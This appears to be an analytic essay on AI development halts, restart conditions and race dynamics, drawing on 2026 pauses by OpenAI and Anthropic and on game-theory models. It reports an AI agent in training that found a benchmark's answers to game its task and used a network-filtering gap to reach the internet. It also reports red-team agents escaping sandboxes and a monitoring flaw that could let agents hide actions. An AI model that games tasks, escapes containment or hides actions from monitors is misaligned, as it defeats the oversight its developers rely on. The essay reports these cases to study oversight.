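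Amodei also rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that people's choices change the risk, so how they build AI matters as much as whether they do. This is a fair criticism of any calculation that treats starting alignment as given. But better work can raise a system's alignment without revealing how much alignment it needs, and Amodei's claim that the right choices can make the risks "very small" depends on both how aligned the system is and how aligned it needs to be.

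Others reject even a slowdown. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen names the precautionary principle as an enemy and argues that any deceleration of AI will cost lives. Like Sunstein, he points to the dangers of precaution, but he doesn't weigh those lives against the lives that a catastrophe would cost. According to Tech Trenches, a technology blog, the analyst Ben Thompson called Amodei's September proposal for pacing AI unrealistic and mostly geared to political control. The blog itself complains that companies have tended to issue their warnings in the same week as a product launch or a financing event, though it admits that it can't prove anyone timed them. Deliberate timing would be a reason to distrust the companies' statements, but not to think the alignment threshold is low.

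### Three halts in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have both halted some of their work since August. None of the halts covered all development.

| Halt | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Hugging Face break-in, and signs that a coming model was dangerous in cybersecurity | Some reinforcement learning, including the largest planned run | Two weeks for most of it, until August 28 for the largest run | Stronger safeguards |
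| OpenAI, September | An agent in training reached the internet | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | 11 days | Gap closed and further security tests done |
| Anthropic, November | No incident, but a higher standard for the next model | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks | Anthropic satisfied with its progress |

OpenAI's August 18 announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, attributed the first pause to the Hugging Face incident and to preliminary evidence that Astra, a model then in development, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety policy. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had also shifted resources towards safety.

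The largest planned run resumed on August 28. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra met the Critical level. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The restart therefore seems to have rested on better safeguards, not on a finding that the model was less dangerous than OpenAI had feared.

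The second pause began with a training task on September 20. An agent had to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using only an offline copy of the web. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, the agent's search tool returned irrelevant results, so it wrote code to query other search engines, but that failed. It then guessed that the task came from a known benchmark, downloaded the benchmark's questions from the offline copy and searched them for the answer. It also found a gap in the network filtering and used it to reach a public chatbot.

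OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The company stopped the run, then paused training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models until it had checked that the gap was closed and tested its defences with further attacks. It also decided not to resume training the model involved, even though the existing training signal had correctly penalised the behaviour.

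During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the internet and found ways to communicate across barriers meant to isolate them. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they found and resumed training on October 1. It reported finding no route to the internet that agents could both "trivially exploit" and hide from its monitoring, which does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit.

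This is the best of the three restart conditions because engineers can test whether a gap in a network filter is open or closed. But the condition concerned containment, and an AI that can't reach the internet can still build a badly aligned successor if its developers have given it that job. The agent's readiness to get around its limits was an alignment problem, and OpenAI's only reported remedy for that was to abandon the model.

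Anthropic moved pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January, though no incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". The main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that Anthropic would postpone the run further if needed.

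Anthropic has put people and money into the delay. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that dozens of its engineers have moved from capability work to safety and security teams, that more than 100 other employees are following, and that the company has dealt with over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. But smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects it to make up for part of the delay.

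Continued capability research could weaken the effect of a halt. If developers stop large training runs but keep finding better methods, the jump in capability when they resume may be larger than it would have been without the halt. A check that works for small steps might miss a problem that appears after a large one. To avoid this, developers would have to halt capability research as well, or resume with a small run.

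### Can outsiders check a halt?

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining begins. Anthropic also decides alone when its security and alignment are good enough. The blog accepts that the company probably did postpone something, because its stock-market filing of October 26 had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. The filing gave protecting the weights from theft as the reason for the delay, and the essay a month later added improving alignment.

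One commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and moved on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception, now that Amodei had made the claim so publicly. The risk of exposure gives some protection against an outright lie, but much less against a real delay that was shorter than it sounded, since only a few people may know what the schedule would otherwise have been.

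Outsiders know more about OpenAI's September pause, but mostly from OpenAI. The company announced on October 23 that it had resumed training 22 days earlier. On October 22, two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reported flaws in OpenAI's internal systems from a pilot review earlier in the year. One flaw could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

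A halt can make a system safer whether or not outsiders can verify the halt. Outside checks matter more for the decision to resume, because the people who judge that the work is good enough also lose out with each week of delay. Anthropic's embedded evaluators, who have access much like an employee's, could confirm that a run had not started and see the tests that justified starting it. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei's essay suggests that an evaluator could judge which research falls under the 14-day waiting period, but not that anyone will check whether the company keeps to it.

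### The problem with restart conditions

Developers who halt because they don't know the threshold face the same problem when they want to resume. Suppose they halt when a system's alignment is 0.80 and decide to resume once it reaches 0.90. By choosing 0.90, they accept the risk that the threshold is higher. They could have made that judgment before they halted, and the halt supports it only if they learned something about the threshold in the meantime.

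Repeated testing makes it easier to meet a condition by luck. Suppose the system's true alignment reaches 0.86 and stays there, the developers test it every week, and each score has a standard deviation of 0.03. A single test has a 9% chance of returning a passing score of 0.90 or more. If errors are independent and developers resume after the first pass, they have a 62% chance of resuming by the tenth week, although the system has not improved since the first test. Averaging every test result since the last change to the system would cut this chance to about 10%, nearly all of it from the first test. But a company under pressure to resume will be tempted to find reasons to exclude the tests it failed.

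Some conditions for ending a halt are easy to judge because they leave out alignment, which matters most for successors. Developers will know when a fixed date has arrived, as in Anthropic's waiting period, or when a security gap has been closed.

Christiano's aim for a slowdown falls in between. Developers would resume full speed once they had the security and governance to stop again. They could meet this condition without knowing the threshold, and outsiders could test some of it, for example by asking a company to shut down a large run at short notice. However, the condition makes resuming safe only if developers notice trouble while they can still stop. In the earlier example, the warning had to work 98% of the time to bring the risk down to 1%. The condition would therefore need a number for how often the warning works.

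### Pachocki's common limits

The most specific recent proposal came on November 22, 2026, from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who suggested that companies agree on a capability level none of them would pass until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the proposal. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) contains the paragraph that sets it out.

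Pachocki would measure capability partly by *perplexity*, which describes how well a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. Log-perplexity is the average of −log *p* over a long text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so lower scores mean better predictions. According to Hindustan Times, the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and at around 0.76 the models began to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics consistently. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the models typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47% at those three scores.

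Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where the typical probability reaches about 50%, though he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects current methods of checking alignment to work less well as models approach that window, and models to get better at recognising tests. This makes the proposal more useful than an arbitrary limit, because developers who rely on monitored steps need to know where their checks start to fail, and 0.70 is at least a guess at that point.

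The guess is weak, though. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. Pachocki can see in hindsight that mathematics arrived at 0.76, but he can't tell from that which capabilities will arrive at 0.70.

The score also measures only pretraining. Mowshowitz notes that it hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the later model was far more capable because of what OpenAI did after pretraining. A company could therefore stay above the limit and still produce a much more capable system. Pachocki lists this weakness himself, along with others reported in Mint's *What is perplexity metric*. One is that nobody knows the lowest possible score. If it were, hypothetically, 0.60, the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would have covered about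 a fifth of the distance to it. An improvement from 0.68 to 0.66, only a quarter as large, would cover a quarter of the remaining distance. Small changes near the minimum could then bring large gains in ability.

Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word, which lowers the average score per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well overall, but one splits it into 100 tokens and scores 0.91, while the other splits it into 130. The second would score 0.70 and appear to have reached Pachocki's window. OpenAI employees answered that this is easy to adjust for and that Pachocki hadn't made a detailed proposal. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports a similar objection from Microsoft's AI chief, and adds that Pachocki has not set an initial limit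 or a date.

Companies could probably reduce most of these problems with measuring capability by combining perplexity with other tests, as Pachocki suggests. The condition for going past the limit is a harder problem. His example of such a condition is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it.

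A better monitor would help developers measure their system's alignment, but not determine how much alignment they need. As the earlier arithmetic showed, even a perfect test barely reduces the required margin when the threshold is very uncertain. The stronger argument for the milestone is that a better monitor would catch more problems in time. A usable milestone might therefore require the monitor to catch 98% of the flaws that testers plant in a model, though that rate would hold only for similar flaws.

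Zach Stein-Perlman, who commented under Davidmanheim's post, thinks this kind of proposal is the wrong way to slow down. He argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, even if it is, and that nobody is likely to find out soon. He adds that companies would keep discovering better methods while they respected the limit. He would rather cap computing power or delay deployment. Davidmanheim defends perplexity as harder to manipulate than most alternatives. But because the risk is high and people are uncertain, he would start by stopping all training until companies agree on the rules. It would be clear when companies had met that condition, though they could agree on bad rules.

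Eight days after Pachocki's proposal, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They describe the September pause as having "a real competitive cost". They want the first shared threshold to depend on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what an AI is doing, but give no figure for it. They also consider it imperative to keep building smarter AI, so they seem to have in mind a limit that companies will eventually pass.

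### Conitzer's working group

In October 2026, at an event run by the nonprofit FAR.AI, Conitzer joined a working group that tried to write a complete list of conditions for going ahead with recursive self-improvement. The group's leader wanted the conditions to be specific, concrete and achievable. One member could not imagine any reasonable list and declined to take part. The others were all sceptical but joined after assurances that nobody had rigged the exercise to produce a particular answer. After two sessions they had a spreadsheet of many conditions, from better cybersecurity to one about space probes.

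The group expected that several conditions would have to hold at once. If there were 20 conditions, each with an independent 90% chance of being met within five years, the chance of meeting them all in that time would be about 12%. A long list can therefore amount to the strong precautionary principle even if every item looks achievable. A shorter list would end the halt sooner, but someone would have to decide which conditions to drop, and how achievable a condition is doesn't determine whether it is necessary.

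Members who pictured different futures would drop different items. Someone who expects AI to stay inside computers will put cybersecurity first and see little use in a condition about space probes. If the group keeps every condition that any member thinks necessary, the most pessimistic member effectively decides when the halt ends, much as the answer under maximin depends on the highest threshold on the list. If it keeps only the conditions that everyone accepts, it may drop the one that matters. The group could settle this by estimating how likely each future is, but that requires the kind of guesswork the halt was supposed to avoid.

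Conitzer points out that the decision to go ahead with recursive self-improvement may not happen at a single moment, like pressing a button, but that people could make it one by drawing a clear red line. A halt needs such a line because AI already does part of the work on its successors, and without one nobody could say what has to stop. He finds conditions for resuming such as better cybersecurity unsatisfying, and would first want people to have a coherent way of thinking about what recursive self-improvement might lead to. It is hard to see how anyone would tell when that condition had been met.

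## What does a larger margin cost when rivals are also building?

Conitzer's group meant its conditions to apply to everyone, but if only one company waits, it alone bears the losses from waiting. The stopping rule for aiming high assumed that the downside of extra alignment work depended only on what the developer itself did. With rivals, it also depends on what they do in the meantime, and a delay that makes one company's system safer can make a catastrophe more likely overall.

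### What a delay costs

Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. In October, according to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote on X that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. In the prospectus it filed the same month, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. Companies list a very wide range of risks in a prospectus, so the warning isn't evidence that Anthropic expects large losses.

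WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called the six-week delay to the next model "substantial" because, he said, the leading US companies are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months. If Anthropic led its nearest US rival by three months, a six-week delay would use up almost half of that lead. The delay didn't interrupt current sales, because Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September and two more models in November. Any lost revenue will come later, when the next model would have been on sale.

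Share prices are a poor measure of the cost. AI stocks fell in September after Amodei first called for a slowdown, but Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. Tech Trenches points out that the index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy it.

A delay also postpones whatever good the AI would have done. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. How much patients lose depends on whether rivals also wait. If one company waits and another releases an equally good model, patients lose little, but the first company loses its lead. If every company waits, they keep their relative positions, but the cures come later.

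### A break-even case

The remaining cost is the chance that a less careful developer goes first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer who starts building successors now has a 10% risk of falling short of the threshold. A delay would cut this to 2%, but a rival with a 40% risk might start during the delay. Let *q* be the chance that it does. If whoever goes first decides the outcome for everyone, the total risk with a delay is

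0.40*q* + 0.02(1 − *q*) = 0.02 + 0.38*q*.

With the delay, the total risk is below 10% only if *q* is below 0.08/0.38, or about 21%. If *q* is 30%, the delay raises the total risk to 13.4%, even though the developer's own system is five times less likely to fail.

The longest delay that still lowers the total risk depends on how close the rival is to being ready. If the rival has a 10% chance of being ready in any given month, the chance that it goes first is 19% with a two-month delay and 27% with a three-month delay. If two months are enough to reach 2%, a two-month delay would lower the total risk and a three-month delay would raise it.

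The rival might have gone first even without a delay. If the chance of that was 50%, the total risk was already 25%, and a delay helps as long as it raises the rival's chance to no more than about 60%. In general, a delay helps as long as the developer loses no more than 21% of its original chance of going first.

The developer is probably least sure of the rival's 40% risk. If that risk is only 20%, the break-even chance of being overtaken rises from 21% to 44%. If it is 10%, the same as the developer's own risk without the delay, then delay lowers the total risk unless the rival is certain to go first. Suppose two developers each have a 10% risk and each wrongly believes the other's is 40%. Both would refuse any delay with more than a 21% chance of being overtaken. They would then run a 10% risk between them, although both could have waited and faced 2%.

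The calculation also assumes that the first success ends the race. If it doesn't, the rival still builds its system, with its own 40% risk. If failures are independent, the total risk is 46% without the delay and 41% with it, so waiting helps whatever *q* is. Anyone who argues for going first because rivals are reckless therefore has to explain how a successful first system would stop the rivals or protect people from what they build.

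### Racing to the precipice

The break-even case treats the rival's carelessness as fixed, but a rival may be careless because it is racing. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled teams that choose their level of safety in response to each other. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the first powerful AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

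A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between teams. If *e* is 0, teams don't mind who wins, and if it is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, ability mostly decides the race, and when it is low, a team can gain a lot by skimping on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *h*, its chance of winning rises by *h*/μ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting another team win, so it gains *h* × *s* × *e*/μ. But it would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases it is now *h* more likely to cause a disaster, so it loses *h*/*n*. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

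*s* = μ/(*en*),

with *s* = 1 if this comes to more than 1. For two teams with μ and *e* both equal to 1, safety is 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five such teams it is 80%.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved two other cases, one where each team knows only its own capability and one where every team knows all the teams' capabilities. The table gives the risks from their formulas for μ = 2.

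| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams makes the race more dangerous, and so does a larger number of teams in most cases. Surprisingly, so does knowing each other's capabilities. A leader who sees a rival close behind cuts back on safety to stay ahead, while one who doesn't know how close the race is has less reason to. *Information Hazards in AI Races*, a later analysis, qualifies this result. Teams that learn each other's capabilities may cut corners if they find they are close, but may compete less if they find they are far apart.

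In this model the chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. If *s* stands for starting alignment, this equals the risk under the uniform prior, where the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. On this reading, the teams race as if they knew nothing about the threshold, though Armstrong and colleagues don't describe it this way.

The same model works with other priors. If *F*(*s*) is the probability that the threshold is at or below *s*, and *f*(*s*) is the prior's density at *s*, gain and loss balance when *e* × *F*(*s*)/μ = *f*(*s*)/*n*. Suppose there are two teams, μ and *e* equal 1, and the prior is a bell curve centred on 0.60. If its standard deviation is 0.05, the teams choose a safety level of about 0.68 and the risk of disaster is under 5%. If it is 0.20, they choose about 0.75 and the risk is 23%. The uniform prior gives the original safety level of 0.50 and risk of 50%.

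The same rivalry is therefore about ten times less dangerous when the teams know roughly where the threshold is. A team that cuts safety near a well-known threshold quickly raises its own chance of disaster, which deters it from cutting further. Under the uniform prior, each small cut adds the same small risk, so no cut looks much worse than the last.

The model simplifies a good deal by assuming that teams choose their safety level once, can't wait, go back or learn from each other's accidents, and all suffer equally from a disaster. It is best at showing the direction of each factor's effect, and its percentages are not forecasts.

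### Conitzer's game

Conitzer models the decision as a game between two players, who each either start recursive self-improvement or don't. Each start brings a benefit of 1 to the player who makes it and none to the other, and does an expected damage of *r* to both. People at the FAR.AI event had disagreed about whether this situation is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did.

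The answer depends on *r* and on whether the risks add up. They add if a second attempt is as dangerous as the first, and don't add at all if recursive self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does, because a second attempt then adds no risk. Conitzer works through three values of *r* for risks that add but only *r* = 3/2 for risks that don't. The other two rows come from the same formulas.

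| Damage *r* | Do the risks add? | Payoff to each if both start | If only you start | If only the other starts | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Yes | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | Both start and gain |
| 3/4 | Yes | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3/2 | Yes | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | Neither starts |
| 1/4 | No | 3/4 | 3/4 | −1/4 | Both start and gain |
| 3/4 | No | 1/4 | 1/4 | −3/4 | Both start and gain |
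| 3/2 | No | −1/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | Either both start or neither does |

If neither player starts, both get 0. When the risks add, starting changes a player's own payoff by 1 − *r* whatever the other does, so each starts if *r* is below 1. If *r* is above 1/2, both do better when neither starts than when both do. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when *r* is between 1/2 and 1. If *r* is above 1, even a completely selfish player does better by not starting.

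When the risks don't add, a player whose rival has already started gains 1 by joining in and suffers no further damage. At *r* = 3/2, neither player wants to go first, but neither wants to be the only one holding back. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*. Conitzer compares it to two tenants in adjoining flats who like candles and suspect that the builder used highly flammable materials. Neither would light the first candle, but once one tenant has, a second candle won't change whether the building burns down, so the other may as well enjoy the candlelight too.

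He finds it odd that anyone would end up in the bad outcome, but suggests that people could drift into it. The tenants have always used tiny candles, and each still expects the other to light candles as usual even though the shops now sell only big ones. AI companies may similarly expect each other to continue with recursive self-improvement because they have always continued with everything else.

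*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds something similar in a race where the winner gains a sizeable advantage. In its model, the players deploy as if there were no risk of catastrophe, however large that risk is. Conitzer's example illustrates how this can happen. Once the other side has started, joining in is worth 1 − *r* and holding back is worth −*r*, so joining in is better by 1 whether *r* is 3/2 or 300.

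Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between his two extremes. If a second attempt adds some fraction *k* of the first one's risk, joining in is worthwhile only when *k* × *r* is below 1. At *r* = 3/2, a player should hold back even after the rival has started if *k* is above two thirds. When *r* is much larger, even a small *k* is reason to hold back, so people who fear extinction should join in only if they are nearly certain that a second attempt adds no risk.

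Players may also disagree about *r*. Suppose one believes it is 3/4 and the other believes it is 3/2. The first, more optimistic player starts regardless. If the risks don't add, it has effectively decided for both, because the second then joins in even though it believes everyone would have been better off if nobody had started.

### Laboratory games with an unknown threshold

Conitzer's players know *r*. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, two economists who study climate agreements, ran experiments on what groups do when nobody knows where the threshold for a catastrophe lies.

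Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, had 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, play a game in groups of ten. There were four versions of the game, each played by ten groups, and the instructions didn't mention the climate. Each student could buy up to 20 chips for a common pool, the first ten at €0.10 each and the rest at €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid each member of the group €0.05. If the pool fell short of a threshold, each member lost €15.

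Before they bought anything, each student proposed a non-binding target for the group and made a non-binding pledge. In the first version, they knew that the threshold was 150 chips, or 15 each. In the second, the threshold was 150 but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. In the third, the loss was €15 but the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, and a computerised spinning wheel set it after everyone had paid. In the fourth, both the threshold and the loss were uncertain.

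Eight of ten groups avoided the loss when the threshold was known, and all ten did when only the size of the loss was uncertain. The two groups that failed did so because one student in each gave far less than promised. When the threshold was uncertain, nine of ten groups bought fewer than 100 chips and were sure to lose, and the tenth had a 93% chance of losing. When both the threshold and the size of the loss were uncertain, seven groups were sure to lose and the other three had chances of losing of 80% to 91%. All four groups that still had a chance of avoiding the loss lost when the wheel was spun.

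Most of this follows from the payoffs. If the threshold is 150 and the other nine students have bought 135 chips between them, the tenth can spend €6 on 15 chips and avoid losing €15. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of losing by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, plus the €0.05 that every chip pays, but the chip costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the group as a whole, so the students are again in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by not buying even though the group would gain if they all bought.

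Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then asked how much uncertainty it takes. If the possible thresholds cover a range of *w* chips, an expensive chip lowers the expected loss by €15/*w* and returns €0.05 to the student who buys it. A student who expects the others to do their share should therefore buy it if *w* is at most 15/0.95, or 15.8. They tested ranges above and below 15.8, again with ten groups of ten in each version. Two of the five rows below reuse the data from 2012.

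| Threshold | Average chips per group | Groups that avoided the loss | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 153.5 | 4 of 10 for certain, 6 with a chance of 30% to 80% | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 117.4 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 112.9 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 77.2 | None (one group had a 7% chance) | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed between a range of ten chips and a range of 20, as the theory predicted. Past that point, students facing a wider range proposed more but contributed less. They said afterwards that they had used their proposals and pledges mainly to get others to contribute.

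*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that later experiments have mostly had the same result, but that groups facing an uncertain threshold still cooperate more than groups facing none. Warning developers about a threshold they can't locate may therefore do some good, even if not enough.

### What carries over to AI developers

The closest match in AI is a limit on capability that several companies would have to respect together, such as the point beyond which their checks stop working. Each company gains by going a little further, while everyone bears the risk. If the companies knew exactly where the limit was, each would have a strong reason to stay below it as long as the others did. If they knew only that it lay somewhere in a wide range, one company's restraint would barely change the odds of crossing it, and companies could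 easily promise more restraint than they deliver.

Unlike the students, who pooled their chips, developers can't add their alignment together to reach the threshold. If one company reaches 0.90 and another starts building successors at 0.60, the second company's system still has to reach the threshold on its own. Companies could, however, jointly hold back from building successors.

The stakes are also larger for AI developers, which favours cooperation. The dividing line of 15.8 chips came from a loss of €15. If the loss were €150, the line would move to about 158 chips, and even the range from 100 to 200, which is 100 chips wide, would fall below it. A developer who believes that failure would kill everyone should therefore be willing to hold back under far more uncertainty than the students were. However, Barrett and Dannenberg didn't test larger losses, and a company's managers may give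 a catastrophe less weight than that belief implies, because holding back makes them lose ground to rivals now and the catastrophe may never come.

AI developers differ from the students in ways that could make restraint either more or less likely. The students were anonymous and played for money only once, whereas a handful of AI companies deal with each other for years and can punish a rival who breaks a promise. But the students all accepted the same odds because they had seen the wheel. Developers disagree about the range, and those who think the threshold is low have no reason to hold back.

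### Anthropic's pause pledge

In 2026 Anthropic ended the unconditional pledge to pause that it had made in its first Responsible Scaling Policy. The break-even case is a defence of that decision, because a company that always stops can raise the total risk if its rivals are much less careful and close behind.

The race model gives a reason to keep the pledge. With two teams, and μ and *e* both 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%. If one team commits to full safety and the other believes it, the second team is under less pressure, and its best safety level rises to about 0.82. The second team wins two times in three, and the total risk of disaster falls to about 12%. The committed team wins less often, but its chance of building a successful AI rises from 25% to 33%, because it never causes a disaster when it wins.

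This works only if the rival believes the pledge and fears a disaster as much as the committed team does. Companies that have dropped one unconditional pledge will find it harder to make the next one believable.

In June 2026 Anthropic suggested that a slowdown might benefit the world. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that this depended on its peers worldwide agreeing and on some means of enforcement. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told CNN that AI was like a car with a gas pedal and no brake. Tech Trenches dismissed the offer as a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse.

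An offer to slow down if rivals do is empty in a prisoner's dilemma, because each company would go ahead even if it were sure the others had stopped. It is what the players need in a stag hunt, where each will hold back once it expects the others to. Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks the companies see a kind of prisoner's dilemma, where none will slow down without assurance that the others won't take advantage. But a company that would slow down if it had that assurance is playing a stag hunt. Martin adds that the stock market discourages slowing down, with Anthropic and OpenAI both preparing at the time to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars.

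Anthropic's delay in November didn't depend on what anyone else did, which makes it better evidence of the company's intentions than the June offer. But it was much shorter than an indefinite pause, and the company had a lead over its rivals, which gave it room to delay.

### The argument over Chinese rivals

The usual objection to a larger margin in the United States is that China would develop powerful AI first. Amodei accepts much of this objection. He wants to slow down without giving up the US lead, and he warns against placing AI in the hands of authoritarian powers.

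One worry is that a Chinese developer would be less careful, which is the 40% in the break-even case, and another is that a Chinese success would itself be a disaster, or close to one. If people count a rival's success as half as bad as a failed process, the delay that cuts the developer's own risk from 10% to 2% is worthwhile only if the chance of the rival going first is below about 12%, down from 21%. If they count it as equally bad, the chance must be below 8%. Someone who holds the second view can therefore reject a delay even if Chinese developers are as careful as American ones.

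*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the view that a country, usually the United States, should race, which it defines as making speed the main goal of AI development. People who hold this view want to avoid rules that slow their own developers and to slow developers in competing countries. They assume, among other things, that another country is racing too or will start. The paper argues that racing has severe problems even for a government that cares only about national self-interest and accepts many of their assumptions.

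The break-even case depends heavily on the assumption about the other country. If Chinese developers are six to 12 months behind and not racing, one is unlikely to overtake during a two-month delay. But they may race because they believe that Americans will, and public statements from each side affect what the other believes. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from a Chinese research centre at Fudan University, pointed out that Anthropic's June call for a slowdown came soon after its stock-market filing. Readers who suspect the motive are unlikely to take the call as a sign that Americans will hold back.

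Amodei believes that an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He estimates that the US lead over China is rarely more than six to 12 months. If American companies slowed down to gain the extra year or two, Chinese developers would therefore catch up unless they slowed down as well.

### How agreements and verification change the best margin

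Amodei's September plan has three steps. Companies would first let embedded evaluators check that they keep their safety commitments. He compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, some of which would need government support because coordination between competitors is legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

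An agreement can make a larger margin worthwhile by lowering the chance that a rival goes first and by giving the rival time to reduce its risk. In the break-even case, if the rival uses its own delay to cut its risk from 40% to 10%, the developer's delay never raises the total risk, even when the rival is certain to go first.

Verification determines how far a developer can rely on the first effect. Suppose a rival would have a 50% chance of going first without inspection. The developer's delay lowers the total risk only if inspection brings that chance below 21%, so inspectors have to catch and stop at least 58% of the rival's attempts. If the rival's chance without inspection is 25%, stopping 16% is enough. Weak inspection can therefore justify some extra margin when the rival is well behind, but it does little good in a close race.

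In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams take more risks when they learn each other's capabilities. Inspectors would avoid most of that effect by reporting only whether a company had kept its safety commitments, although public benchmarks already give competitors a fair idea of how close they are to each other.

Barrett and Dannenberg think negotiators should create a penalty of their own instead of relying on fear of the threshold. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that stayed out. If the lost trade costs more than a country would gain by staying out, each country wants to join as long as enough others do. A similar agreement on AI could bar companies that pass a fixed capability limit from selling to the members' governments. The limit might be in the wrong place, but everyone would know where it was, whereas the students in the uncertain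 games didn't know where the threshold was. A number like the one Pachocki proposed could serve as the limit even if it is a poor guide to where the danger starts.

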